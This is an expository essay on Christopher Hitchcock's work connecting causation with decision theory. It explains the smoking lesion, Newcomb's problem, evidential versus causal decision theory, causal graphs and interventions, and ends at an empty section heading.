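# Christopher Hitchcock on causal models, rational choice and the smoking lesion

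## The smoking lesion, Newcomb's problem and two rules of choice

Christopher Hitchcock is a philosopher of science at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). His faculty page, Caltech's *Christopher Hitchcock*, says that he studies the variety of causal concepts used in the sciences, in law and in everyday life. Two of his papers connect causation with decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. In *Causal Decision Theory and Decision-theoretic Causation*, Hitchcock (1996) observes that theories of causation and theories of rational choice both run into trouble with misleading correlations, and that both remove them by carefully dividing up the possible cases. He asks whether one could start with a theory of choice and use it to explain why a theory of causation has the form it does. Twenty years later, in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*,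 he takes up Clark Glymour and Christopher Meek's 1994 proposal that a chooser intervenes on the world from outside. He extends it to people who already know something about the future, from a crystal ball or a time traveller.

Both papers are part of a long debate over two rules of choice. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you should choose the act with the best expected outcome, calculated with the probabilities you would have if you learned that you do it. Under causal decision theory (CDT), you should choose the act whose expected effects are best, ignoring what the act merely indicates. The two rules agree in most decisions, so philosophers have argued mainly over invented cases where they differ. The two that matter most here are the smoking lesion and Newcomb's problem.

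### The smoking lesion

Suppose that smoking is harmless, but a gene makes people more likely both to smoke and, by a separate route, to get lung cancer. You would enjoy smoking but hate to get cancer, and you do not know whether you carry the gene. Should you smoke? Stern calls this world "Big Tobacco's Dream" in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*. Other writers use a lesion instead of a gene, which gives the case its usual name. *Smoking Lesion*, an entry on the Alignment Forum website, describes the set-up as needlessly confusing because it contradicts the facts about smoking.

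In the 1950s those facts were still in dispute. The *British Medical Journal* had urged that the public be warned about cigarettes, and the statistician Ronald Fisher protested that nobody had yet excluded other explanations of the figures. In *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking*, Fisher (1957) suggested that incipient cancer might lead people to smoke, or that a person's genotype might influence both smoking and cancer. *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (Fisher 1958) supported the genetic explanation with records of male twins. Smoking habits differed distinctly in 24 per cent of identical pairs, compared with 51 per cent of fraternal pairs, which is some evidence that genes affect who smokes. Fisher had no twin data on cancer, so the idea that the same genes also cause cancer was conjecture.

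The conjecture was wrong. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* recounts that scientists rejected it in the 1950s mainly because lung cancer had become much more common within a few decades, too short a time for a population's genes to change much. Fisher replied that he had never meant the genotype to explain the rise, only the difference between smokers and non-smokers. A more direct test did not come until 1996. It compared identical twins of whom only one smoked, and found more lung cancer in the smokers.

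Decision theorists kept the hypothesis for its structure, so its falsity does not matter to them. Stalnaker's *Letter to David Lewis* (1980), written in May 1972, already describes a man who is deciding whether to smoke and takes seriously two explanations of the statistics, one of them genetic. The dissertation *Rational Decision Theory* (1983) lists "Fisher's smoking gene problem" among the well-known counterexamples to evidential theories.

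### Newcomb's problem

You see two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast your choice, and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it forecast that you would take that box alone. You know all of this.

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
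|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), and published it in 1969 as "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". The two principles are dominance (choosing an act that turns out better in every possible state of the world) and maximising expected utility, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Nozick didn't specify the predictor's exact accuracy, only that the chooser has "enormous confidence" in it. In *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, Schmidtz and Wright (2008) set it at 90 per cent so that they can calculate.

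Nozick himself discussed a medical case alongside Newcomb's problem, and Schmidtz and Wright retell it. Joe does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died of an inheritable disease that is correlated with an inclination toward academic life. Joe would like to be an academic, but he considers becoming an athlete because athletes are less likely to be that man's sons. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career for this reason, since Joe's choice cannot change who his father was. In Joe's case, as in the smoking lesion and Newcomb's problem, the act is correlated with something important that it does not cause.

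### Scoring an act by conditioning on it

The evidential rule has a good reason behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that if she is going to pass the exam, studying is wasted effort, and if she is going to fail, it is wasted too. By dominance she should not study. Her mistake is to treat passing and failing as fixed, when studying makes passing more likely. Richard Jeffrey's decision theory of 1965 corrects the mistake by letting the probability of each state depend on the act. If S₁, S₂ and so on are the possible states and u is the value of doing A in a given state, then

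V(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) × u(A, Sᵢ)

where P(Sᵢ | A) is the probability of the state given that you do A. EDT says to choose the act with the highest V.

Suppose half the population has the gene. Among carriers, 80 per cent smoke and 90 per cent get cancer. Among non-carriers, 20 per cent smoke and 10 per cent get cancer. Within each group, smokers and non-smokers get cancer at the same rate. Smoking has a utility of +10 and cancer −100.

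With these figures, half of all people smoke, and four in five smokers carry the gene. The probability of cancer given that you smoke is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Only one in five abstainers carries the gene, so the probability for them is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Under EDT, smoking has a value of 10 − 74 = −64 and abstaining a value of −26, so the theory recommends abstaining. Because the probability of cancer is 0.48 higher for smokers, EDT would recommend smoking only if the disutility of cancer were less than about 21.

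These probabilities have to be your own, after you have taken account of everything you know about yourself. Stern adds this proviso to block the "tickle defence" of smoking. Suppose that the gene leads people to smoke only by giving them a craving, and that you can feel whether you have the craving. Your choice then gives you no further evidence about the gene. Cancer is equally likely whether or not you smoke, so EDT, like CDT, recommends smoking. For the two rules to disagree, your choice must still give you evidence about the gene.

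In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is 90 per cent accurate, the score for taking one box is 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. The score for taking both is 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. Taking one box is therefore the right choice under EDT, and it remains so for any accuracy above 50.05 per cent if each dollar is worth the same to you as the last.

The phrase "90 per cent accurate" is ambiguous here, a point Schmidtz and Wright credit to Isaac Levi. It could mean that nine in ten of those who take one box were forecast to do so, which the calculation requires, or that nine in ten forecasts come true. Suppose the predictor expects 10 of 100 players to take one box and 90 to take both, and nine in ten forecasts of each kind are right. Nine of the 10 take one box, but so do nine of the 90, so only half of the 18 people who take one box find the million.

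### Scoring an act with the background held fixed

Causal decision theorists accept the arithmetic and reject the use of it. Their own rule comes in several forms. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, brought the causal theory to print in a version that weighs outcomes by the probability that they would come about if you did the act. The form that matters most for Hitchcock uses a partition, a set of mutually exclusive possibilities that together cover every case. Brian Skyrms, in the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, lets each K be a full description of the factors that you cannot influence, and each C a description of factors that you can. Then

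U(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) × Σⱼ P(Cⱼ | Kᵢ, A) × u(A, Kᵢ, Cⱼ)

The inner sum is the expected value of the act within one fixed background, and the outer sum averages over the backgrounds. Unlike EDT, this rule weights each background by P(Kᵢ), which is the same for every act. The rule still conditions on the act within each background, where a remaining link between act and outcome can count as the act's influence.

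In the lesion the background is whether you have the gene.

| | Gene (probability 0.5) | No gene (probability 0.5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 10 − 90 = −80 | 10 − 10 = 0 | −40 |
| Abstain | −90 | −10 | −50 |

Smoking comes out ahead by 10, the value of the pleasure, and would do so whatever the probability of the gene.

In Newcomb's problem, the background factor is the predictor's forecast. Let q be the probability that the predictor expected you to take one box. Under CDT, taking one box has an expected value of q × $1,000,000, and taking both has an expected value of q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. CDT therefore favours taking both boxes by $1,000, whatever the value of q and however accurate the predictor is.

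To apply the formula, you need to know what depends on your act, because the cases must be divided by something your act doesn't influence. Schmidtz and Wright give a second table for Newcomb's problem, with the columns "the predictor is correct" and "the predictor is mistaken". If these columns have fixed probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the formula favors taking one box by a wide margin. But once the prediction has been made, your choice determines whether it is correct. If the predictor expected you to take one box, taking one makes the prediction true and taking both makes it false. Correctness therefore can't serve as a fixed background for your choice.

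Sometimes you do not know what explains the correlation. The man in Stalnaker's letter thinks it equally likely that a genetic link explains the statistics and that smoking causes cancer. He cannot affect which of these is true, so CDT treats the two explanations as background conditions and averages over them. Suppose that, if smoking is the cause, it raises the risk from 0.26 to 0.74, the same gap as before. Smoking then scores −64 and abstaining −26 on the causal explanation, while on the genetic one they score −40 and −50. The averages are −52 for smoking and −38 for abstaining, so under CDT he should not smoke. With these figures, the same holds whenever the chance that smoking is the cause exceeds about 21 per cent. EDT gives smoking −64 and abstaining −26 however likely each explanation is, because its scores depend only on the correlation.

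### Whether a sign is a reason

Gibbard and Harper called the two scores an act's value, meaning how welcome the act is as news, and its utility, meaning how effective it is in getting what you want. In the lesion case, smoking is bad news about your genes but does not change them. Stalnaker wrote to Lewis that if an act is merely evidence of a desirable state, "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" to do it, because the agent would be changing the evidence while knowing that the facts stayed the same.

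CDT's advice looks less obvious when a million dollars is at stake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most common objection to CDT is that people who take one box do better. On the figures above, they average $900,000, while people who take both average $101,000. Causal theorists answer that the problem rewards irrationality, and that each person who took one box and found the million would have had $1,000 more by taking both. They can also grant that it is rational to train yourself beforehand to be someone who takes one box, since that might affect the forecast, but by the time you face the boxes it is too late to do so. This reply is consistent, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks that a rule of choice should be judged by how well its followers do.

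Schmidtz and Wright test the intuition by making the opaque box transparent. They would then take both boxes, and they conclude that people are drawn to a single box because they doubt that the choice has no influence on the contents. That may be true of many people, but it does not settle the dispute, because taking both boxes is also rational under EDT once you can see inside, when your choice gives no further evidence about the million.

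Horwich (1985), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, defends the evidential side. He argues that intuitions about familiar decisions cannot settle the question, since the two theories give the same advice there. He objects instead that CDT builds in an arbitrary bias about time, that it implies there are situations in which every possible act would be irrational, and that it separates what you ought to do from what you ought to hope for. A follower of CDT who has not yet decided whether to smoke should indeed hope to learn that she will abstain, because that would be good news about her genes, but she should smoke all the same. Stalnaker had accepted a parallel result for Newcomb's problem in 1972. He held that after taking both boxes, you should bet that the million is not there, but you still have no reason to wish that you had chosen differently. Horwich counts this separation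 as a defect, but for Stalnaker it is the ordinary difference between changing the odds on a fact and changing the fact.

Horwich's remaining complaint is that CDT is more complex than EDT. Part of the complexity is clear from the partition formula, which requires first sorting the world into what the act can affect and what it cannot, whereas EDT needs only probabilities and values.

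## Whether causation explains rational choice or the reverse

CDT needs a partition, so it seems to depend on a prior theory of causation. In a 1996 paper, Hitchcock asks whether the dependence could run the other way. He starts from a similarity between CDT and probabilistic theories of causation.

### One remedy for misleading correlations

On a probabilistic theory, a cause makes its effect more likely. On this view, smoking causes lung cancer because smokers are more likely to get it, even though many never do. *A Generalized Probabilistic Theory of Causal Relevance* (Hitchcock 1993) begins with the simplest version, in which C causes E if P(E | C) > P(E | not-C). The smoking lesion is a counterexample, since in that case smokers have a higher risk of cancer although smoking is harmless.

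Later theories, such as the one by Ellery Eells that Hitchcock adapts, divide the population into background contexts. Each context G holds fixed the other factors that matter to the effect. Here is the resulting definition, followed by CDT's rule for comparing two acts, A and B, where V(A, K) is the expected value of A given the background K:

C promotes E if P(E | C, Gᵢ) > P(E | not-C, Gᵢ) for every i

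A is better than B if Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) × V(A, Kᵢ) > Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) × V(B, Kᵢ)

In the lesion case, the background in both formulas is whether you have the gene.

| Group | Cancer risk if they smoke | Cancer risk if they abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Carriers | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Non-carriers | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Within each group, smoking makes no difference to the probability of cancer, so it does not promote cancer under the causal definition. In the decision formula, the risk of cancer likewise lowers the value of both acts equally.

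The formulas differ in what they do after dividing the cases. Suppose that smoking raised carriers' risk from 0.7 to 0.9 but lowered non-carriers' risk from 0.2 to 0.1. Eells would call smoking a "mixed" cause, because it has different effects in different contexts. CDT averages over the contexts instead. If half the population carries the gene, smoking adds 0.05 to the risk, an expected loss of 5, which is less than the pleasure of 10, so CDT recommends smoking. Eells also treats the probabilities as objective physical relations between types of event, whereas CDT uses the chooser's own degrees of belief. Anyone who wants to derive one theory from the other has to explain these differences as well as the shared partition.

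### Two orders of explanation

The name "causal decision theory" (CDT) suggests that causation is conceptually prior to rational choice. Hitchcock writes that, on this view, CDT has its structure because it aims to tell us about the expected effects of our actions. But that leaves the structure of the theory of causation unexplained. He therefore explores the prospects for a "decision-theoretic causation", which would explain that structure in terms of a conceptually prior theory of decision. He does not promise in the introduction that the project will succeed.

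Is it rational to do A for the sake of B because A causes B, or does A count as a cause of B because it is rational to do A for the sake of B? Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, call this a Euthyphro question, after the dialogue in which Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or it is pious because they love it.

Hitchcock had already used a decision to correct a theory of causation in his 1993 paper. In an example he takes from Paul Humphreys, 20 per cent of patients recover on a placebo, 40 per cent on a moderate dose of a drug and 90 per cent on a strong dose. If placebos and strong doses are equally common, patients who do not get the moderate dose have a 55 per cent chance of recovery, so the moderate dose prevents recovery under the definition above. Hitchcock objects that a doctor would be foolish to withhold the moderate dose on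 these grounds from a patient who cannot afford the strong one. He proposes that causal claims convey how the probability of recovery varies with the dose, which is also what the doctor needs to know. The example makes decisions a good test of a theory of causation but does not make them more basic than causation, because a theory on which causation comes first should also give doctors good guidance.

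### Choosing the partition without causal knowledge

An account of causation in terms of rational choice would have to start with a rule of choice that doesn't mention causes, then show why someone who follows it should divide up the cases as the causal formula does. CDT in its usual form cannot be that rule, because its backgrounds consist of factors you can't influence, and influence is a causal notion.

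The partition in the causal formula depends on causal knowledge too. When Hitchcock tests whether smoking causes cancer, he holds exposure to asbestos fixed, but not pollutants in the lungs. If smoking causes cancer by depositing pollutants, then among people with equally polluted lungs smokers will be at no greater risk, and smoking will appear not to cause cancer. Treating the two factors differently requires knowing which of them smoking affects. Hitchcock accepts this and takes causal relevance as primitive, using probabilities only to sort relevant factors into those that promote an effect, those that prevent it and those that do both.

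A theory could try to use probabilities alone by dividing people according to the "homogeneous" partition that Papineau (1985) describes, in which no further subdivision changes how often the outcome occurs. You can recognise such a partition from frequencies, but it would divide people by the pollutants in their lungs as readily as by asbestos. Excluding everything later than the act would solve that problem, but it would also assume what a decision-first theory has to explain, namely why a chooser should treat the past as fixed.

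More recent theories base causal structure on large patterns of correlation rather than on the order of events in time. Papineau, who once defended such a theory, explains in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation* (2025) how it can avoid circularity. Leaving out a common cause can mislead you, as when you have data on smoking and cancer but not on the gene, and adding the gene exposes the mistake. The theory can then identify the true causal structure with the one that adding more variables would not overturn.

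Papineau now rejects these theories for a different reason. Suppose that birth control pills directly raise the risk of thrombosis, but also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which causes thrombosis too. If the two influences exactly cancel, pills and thrombosis are uncorrelated even though pills affect thrombosis by two routes. Such a balance would be a rare coincidence, so researchers can usually ignore it. But it is clearly possible, and a theory that identifies causation with correlations implies that it is impossible.

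Papineau's replacement adds laws to the probabilities. Suppose that blood pressure depends on weight, anxiety and a random term for everything else. You can rearrange the equations so that weight depends on blood pressure, and they will fit the data equally well, but their random terms will be correlated. Papineau takes the causal order to be the one in which the random terms are independent. If he is right, the theory of causation gets its structure from laws and independent sources of variation, without relying on a theory of choice.

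### Price and the agent's point of view

The closest rival to Hitchcock's proposal is Huw Price's agency view. In the 1991 version, A causes B if and only if bringing about A would be an effective strategy for a free agent who wanted B above all. Price and Liu describe this approach as reading CDT "backwards". On this reading, CDT correctly describes how causal beliefs go with rational choices, but the choices explain what the causal beliefs amount to.

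Price and Liu defend it with an example from the philosopher Michael Dummett. You find that whenever you say "Click!" before opening an envelope, it does not contain a bill. You keep this up for several months, investigate, and find no ordinary explanation. Price and Liu add a charge of tuppence for saying the word. A causal theorist would not pay, since the bill is either in the envelope already or not. But she needs a reason to deny that saying "Click!" keeps bills away. If her reason is that causes never come after their effects, she must explain why rational choice should respect that rule. If instead she decides what is a cause by asking what it is rational to do, she cannot appeal to causation to settle whether paying is rational.

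Price and Liu expect a theorist who explains causation in terms of rational choice to end up with EDT, because defining rationality in causal terms would then be circular. This creates a difficulty in the smoking lesion case, where smoking is stipulated to be harmless. When your choice is still evidence about your genes, EDT favours abstaining as a way to avoid cancer. If causes are whatever it is rational to use as means, it follows that smoking causes cancer. An agency theorist therefore has to show that the correlation disappears from the point of view of someone deciding.

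Price argued in 1991 that deliberating agents treat their acts as having an independent causal history. If your genes don't influence whether you smoke, your chance of carrying the gene is 0.5 whether or not you smoke, and so is your risk of cancer. The verdict is correct, but "independent causal history" is a causal notion. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and James Woodward similarly object that agency theories in general are circular, because bringing something about is already causing it. Price later appealed instead to the authority that agents have over their own decisions. Whatever your evidence about what you will do, you can decide otherwise.

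In *Can We Reduce Causal Direction to Probabilities?*, Papineau offers what he calls a "mirror image" of Price's account. The joint effects of a common cause are usually correlated, while the joint causes of a common effect usually are not. He uses this asymmetry to explain the direction of causation, and then uses causation to explain agency.

### Fernandes on proper deliberation

Alison Fernandes tries to keep the link with deliberation and remove the causal assumption. In her dissertation, *A Deliberative Account of Causation* (2016), and an article, *A Deliberative Approach to Causation*, she argues that A is a cause of B if and only if deciding on A for the sake of B, in "proper deliberation", would be good evidence of B. She defines proper deliberation without mentioning causes. It requires that your decision would be good evidence that you will carry it out, and that your other evidence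 leaves open both what you will decide and whether B is the case.

Fernandes gives the example of Tamsin, who usually takes an umbrella when she sees rain, so her decision to take it is evidence of rain but does not cause it. If Tamsin has already seen the weather, she cannot properly deliberate about whether to make it rain, and if she hasn't, her decision is no guide to the weather. Fernandes treats the smoking gene in the same way, with an argument like the tickle defence. If the gene works through a desire to smoke, the desire is already evidence about the gene, and the decision adds nothing to it. A smoker need not notice the significance of her desire, as long as it is accessible to her, because Fernandes is concerned with the evidence people have, not what they believe.

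One could object that evidence is a causal notion. Fernandes replies that its role in inquiry gives us enough understanding of evidence for the account to be informative. She also claims only that causal and evidential relations correspond, not that one reduces to the other. The correspondence explains why people making choices should care about causes. Explaining this is a more modest aim than deriving the mathematics of causation from a theory of choice.

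This is a good answer to the charge of circularity, but it creates a problem elsewhere in the account. Good evidence, as Fernandes defines it, must settle whether B is the case. That excludes the partial correlation between smoking and the gene, but it also excludes ordinary smoking as a cause of cancer, since most smokers never get the disease. She sketches an extension in which A matters to B if deciding on A changes B's probability. The extended account then handles the lesion only if the desire is as informative about the gene as the decision is. In the version of the lesion where EDT and CDT disagree, your decision is still informative after you take your desires into account, so this defence does not cover it. Fernandes accepts a similar limit for Newcomb's problem. She needs her account to rule out backward causation only in realistic cases, and she thinks it plausible that Newcomb's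 problem does involve backward causation.

### What the "cause" in causal decision theory is

*Old Problems for the Agency Theory of Causal Discourse* raises another objection to Price, that his theory cannot account for claims about what caused a particular event. Hitchcock's 2013 paper "What Is the 'Cause' in Causal Decision Theory?" bears on whether someone making a choice needs such claims.

Suppose you want a window broken and someone else has just thrown a rock at it. If you throw too, your rock will knock theirs aside and break the window, but throwing takes some effort. Your throw would cause the breaking, but the window will break anyway, so you have no reason to throw. Gallow quotes Hitchcock's answer in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*. CDT uses causal dependence, which concerns whether the chance of the outcome would be different if you acted differently,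 rather than "actual causation", the relation between your throw and the breaking. The birth control pills can be treated the same way. Someone who cares only about thrombosis needs to know the balance of the two influences, and if they cancel, she has no reason to take or avoid the pills.

The usual summary of CDT, that you should choose the act whose expected effects are best, is therefore inaccurate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Hedden builds on Hitchcock's points when he criticises it. *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (Hedden 2023) concludes that we should replace CDT with a rule that evaluates acts by what would be likely to happen if you did them. The window case is one of three kinds in which Hedden thinks causation and counterfactuals (claims about what would happen if things were different) do not match.

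Hedden's second case is a choice between going for a walk and staying at home, when you like walking. The walk does not cause itself, so Hedden suspects that CDT will leave out its value. Gallow replies that CDT assigns values to combinations of an act and a state, so the value of the act is included. If a walk and cake at dinner are each worth 2, and the chance of cake is 50% either way, walking scores 3 and staying at home scores 1. The lesion calculation likewise included the pleasure of smoking.

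The third case is a pair of bets on Q, the proposition that the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe together entail that you will take bet A.

| | Q true | Q false |
|---|---|---|
| Take bet A | +$1 | −$10 |
| Take bet B | +$10 | −$1 |

B looks better in both columns, but nobody who takes B can win, since taking it makes Q false. Hedden argues that causal decision theory has to treat Q as fixed, because you cannot influence the laws or the initial state. Gallow answers that Q cannot be one of David Lewis's backgrounds, because those must be independent of your choice. If Q is true and you take A, Q would have been false had you taken B.

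Gallow claims more broadly that all the founders of CDT accepted counterfactual versions of it, so Hedden's theory is a form of CDT rather than a competitor. Judging by the textual evidence he gives, most of the dispute is about the name. A real disagreement remains about what to do when there is no fact about what would have happened, or even about how likely each outcome would have been.

Counterfactual wording does not by itself remove the need for causal knowledge. Suppose you took both boxes from a perfect predictor and found only $1,000. You could say that if you had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and you would have got the million. You could also say that you would have got nothing, because the opaque box was already empty. As Gallow explains, CDT needs the second reading, which holds fixed everything your choice does not causally influence. Lewis tried to define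 such a reading without mentioning causes, by ranking possible worlds according to their similarity to ours. Fernandes objects that he picked the standards of similarity to match our causal judgements and never explained why a chooser should care about those standards.

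## Choosing as intervening

To follow CDT, you have to know what your act influences. In his 2016 paper, Hitchcock represents this knowledge with causal graphs, on which Glymour and his students Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines did pioneering work. A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, with no loops. Once you add probabilities, you can calculate what would happen if someone changed a variable from outside.

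### The lesion as a causal graph

The smoking lesion needs three variables:

smoking ← gene → cancer

There is no arrow between smoking and cancer, because smoking is harmless in this story. To turn the picture into a model, you give each variable a probability for every setting of its direct causes, which are known as its parents. With the earlier figures for the lesion, multiplying gives the probability of any combination, for example

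P(gene, smoke, cancer) = P(gene) × P(smoke | gene) × P(cancer | gene) = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36

This multiplication relies on the Causal Markov Condition, according to which, once you know a variable's parents, the variable is independent of every other variable in the graph that it does not affect, directly or indirectly. Stern gives the example of sunscreen and ice cream, whose sales rise and fall together because of the weather. If you know the weather, the sales of one don't help you predict the sales of the other. Likewise, smoking and cancer are no longer correlated once you know whether someone has the gene.

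The condition is plausible only if the graph includes every common cause of its variables, so the gene has to be in it. But you can leave out anything that affects only one variable, such as a friend who offers you a cigarette.

### Cutting the arrow from the gene

An intervention on smoking is a left-out cause of this kind. Nothing in the graph influences it, it affects other variables only through smoking, and it can fix whether you smoke. Controlled trials use such interventions. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, imagines that people who take a certain substance get a disease less often, perhaps only because they care more about their health and exercise more. If experimenters decide who takes the substance, taking it is no longer a sign of caring about health, so the correlation should disappear if that was its only source.

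In the graph, an intervention removes the arrow from the gene to smoking and leaves the other arrow in place. In the formula, you replace P(smoke | gene) with 1 for both carriers and non-carriers. The result is called the manipulated distribution.

| | People who smoke anyway | Everyone, after an intervention to smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Gene and cancer | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Gene, no cancer | 0.04 | 0.05 |
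| No gene, cancer | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| No gene, no cancer | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Risk of cancer | 0.37 ÷ 0.50 = 0.74 | 0.50 ÷ 1 = 0.50 |

Carriers make up four fifths of the first column but only half of the second. The risk of cancer is 0.50 whether the agent intervenes to smoke or to abstain, so smoking scores 10 − 50 = −40 and abstaining −50, the same as under CDT. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, P(cancer | smoke) = 0.74 and P(cancer | do(smoke)) = 0.50.

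Intervening on smoking leaves in place the arrows that lead out of it. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, adds two variables to the lesion case: your popularity, which depends partly on whether you smoke, and your hair colour, which doesn't. Intervening to smoke changes your probable popularity but is no evidence about your hair or your genes. Smoking is a "collider", or common effect, of the gene and the intervention. Independent causes of a collider stay uncorrelated as long as you have not learned its value or the value of anything it affects.

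All this applies to what Hitchcock calls hard interventions. A soft intervention would influence whether you smoke without removing the gene's own influence.

### Newcomb's problem as a causal graph

In Newcomb's problem, your choice comes after the prediction, so it does not cause it. Stern argues that the prediction does not cause the choice either, because the predictor forecasts what you do without controlling it. By the Markov condition, the correlation between them must then come from a common cause, such as your earlier behaviour or state of mind. If we call this your disposition, the graph is

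choice ← disposition → prediction

with further arrows from the choice and the prediction to the payoff.

Suppose that you are equally likely to be disposed to take one box or both, that the predictor reads dispositions perfectly, and that nine people in ten act as they are disposed to. If you learn that someone took one box, the probability that the predictor foresaw it is 0.9, which is why EDT prefers one box. Intervening on the choice removes the arrow from disposition to choice, so the million is in the box with probability 0.5 whichever choice you set. Taking one box then has an expected payoff of $500,000 and taking both has one of $501,000, so taking both is better by the usual $1,000.

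### One rule and two views of choice

In *Conditioning and Intervening*, Glymour and Meek use this machinery to argue that much of the dispute between the two theories depends on the distinction between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an action that brings the event about. Both camps can use the evidential rule and choose the act with the highest conditional expected utility, but EDT's defenders condition on "I smoke" and CDT's on "I intervene to make myself smoke". In a passage that Stern quotes, Glymour and Meek call the disagreement "a substantive difference about the causal processes at work" when people decide. They do not side with either camp. You should do what CDT recommends if your choice is an intervention, and what EDT recommends if your genes influence it as they influence everyone else's smoking.

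The proposal is attractive because the evidential rule is hard to argue with in the abstract. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, cites Papineau's remark that advice to make the results you want as probable as possible seems to need no further justification. Under the proposal, a causal theorist could accept that advice and still smoke. She could also answer Horwich's complaint about complexity, although the proposal moves some of the complexity from the rule of choice to the account of what a choice is, rather than removing it.

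### The question that CDT answers

According to Gallow's *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Hitchcock broadly agrees with this diagnosis. Gallow thinks that choices made with foreknowledge refute it. In the passage Gallow quotes, Hitchcock begins with vague questions, such as "What should I do?" CDT, as Glymour and Meek understand it, replaces them with a precise one: if I intervened to set my act, which setting would have the highest expected payoff? Hitchcock holds that CDT answers this question correctly, and that clarifying the question is philosophical progress. Gallow shows that Hitchcock's method gives the same advice as CDT whenever you have no foreknowledge. It therefore recommends smoking and taking both boxes in the two standard cases.

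An evidential theorist could accept these answers and still deny that this is the question a rational person should ask. Hitchcock's "causal decision metatheory" at least makes the disagreement clear. As Stern explains it, this is the thesis that anyone discussing a decision problem should use a causal model to state both the assumed causal structure and the question. An insurer who learns that a client smokes and a person deciding whether to smoke can use the same graph of the lesion, but the insurer should put the risk of cancer at 0.74, while the person who intervenes should put it at 0.50. Hitchcock credits the idea to Glymour and Meek, and Stern endorses it.

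Hitchcock considers only people who are certain of a single causal model and whose probabilities match those in the model, a simplification that matters later.

### When you already feel the urge

According to the tickle defence, EDT also recommends smoking once you can feel the craving, so there is less need for interventions. Stern names Eells and Price as prominent defenders of this strategy. Eells was an evidential theorist who nonetheless recommended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

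To check the argument, add the craving to the graph as the gene's only route to smoking:

smoking ← craving ← gene → cancer

Suppose that seven in eight carriers and one in eight non-carriers have the craving, and that nine in ten people with the craving smoke, compared with one in ten without it. Then 80 per cent of carriers and 20 per cent of non-carriers smoke, as in the original example. If you feel the craving, the probability that you carry the gene is 0.875, and by the Markov condition your choice does not change it. Your risk of cancer is therefore 0.80 whether or not you smoke. Smoking scores −70 and abstaining −80, so smoking is the better choice under EDT, even though the calculation does not use interventions.

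The tickle defence fails if the gene also affects smoking in a way you cannot feel. Stern describes a similar version of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor considers both your inclination and whether you will follow through on it. Even if you notice that you are inclined to take one box, taking it is further evidence about the prediction. The defence therefore makes conflicts between the two theories rarer than they first appear, but does not rule them out.

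### Choices with no room for an intervention

Interventions must come from outside the model, but Schwarz objects that a real choice may have no outside cause. In the version of Newcomb's problem above, the predictor makes mistakes because people sometimes act against their disposition. Schwarz instead supposes that the predictor errs because it has imperfect evidence about your disposition, which fully determines your choice, so no outside cause can change it. A robot's choices may always be determined in this way, yet it still has decisions to make, and many people study decision theory in order to program such machines. Schwarz concludes that a theory of choice should not presuppose a will that is free from prior causes.

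Stern reaches a similar conclusion about a predictor that cannot be wrong. Nothing can change your choice without also changing the prediction, because the prediction could then be wrong. The only way to get the million is to influence your own behaviour before the predictor makes its forecast. Stern still thinks that you face a decision when you stand before the boxes, because you don't know what the predictor forecast. He argues that some choosers should regard themselves as intervening, some should not, and some should be unsure, and that a good theory should advise all of them.

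Interventionists can reply by restricting what counts as a choice. In Stern's statement of the argument, a choice is genuine only if the other factors in the model do not cause it, and standards of rationality apply only to genuine choices. You should therefore choose as if you were intervening, even if you think it unlikely that you are. This position is consistent, but it implies that Schwarz's robot should choose as if it were intervening, even though its programmers know that it is not.

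Hitchcock asks what would happen if you intervened, and answering may not require that anything could produce the intervention, since you can calculate the manipulated distribution either way. But if nothing could produce it, Glymour and Meek's claim that the evidential rule is enough faces a problem, because a standard conditional probability requires an event with some chance of happening. Stern argues that if interventions are merely hypothetical and have probability zero, supposing one resembles the counterfactual reasoning of CDT more than the conditioning of EDT. Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, argues instead that one can regard the probabilities after an intervention as a particular kind of conditional probability.

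Schwarz's second objection is that some events count as interventions although they have nothing to do with choosing. Random electrical fluctuations in your muscles might occasionally make you take one box whatever your disposition. They are independent of the disposition and they determine the act, so they meet the technical definition. But they do not respond to what you believe or want, and it would be odd to judge an act by supposing that a muscle twitch produced it. An interventionist can add the requirement, stated by Stern, that the outside causes of the act include the intention you form by deliberating. This excludes the twitch, but it also means that someone who sees herself as intervening must hold a substantial view about where her intentions come from, which she cannot get from the graph alone.

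### Uncertainty about the causal model

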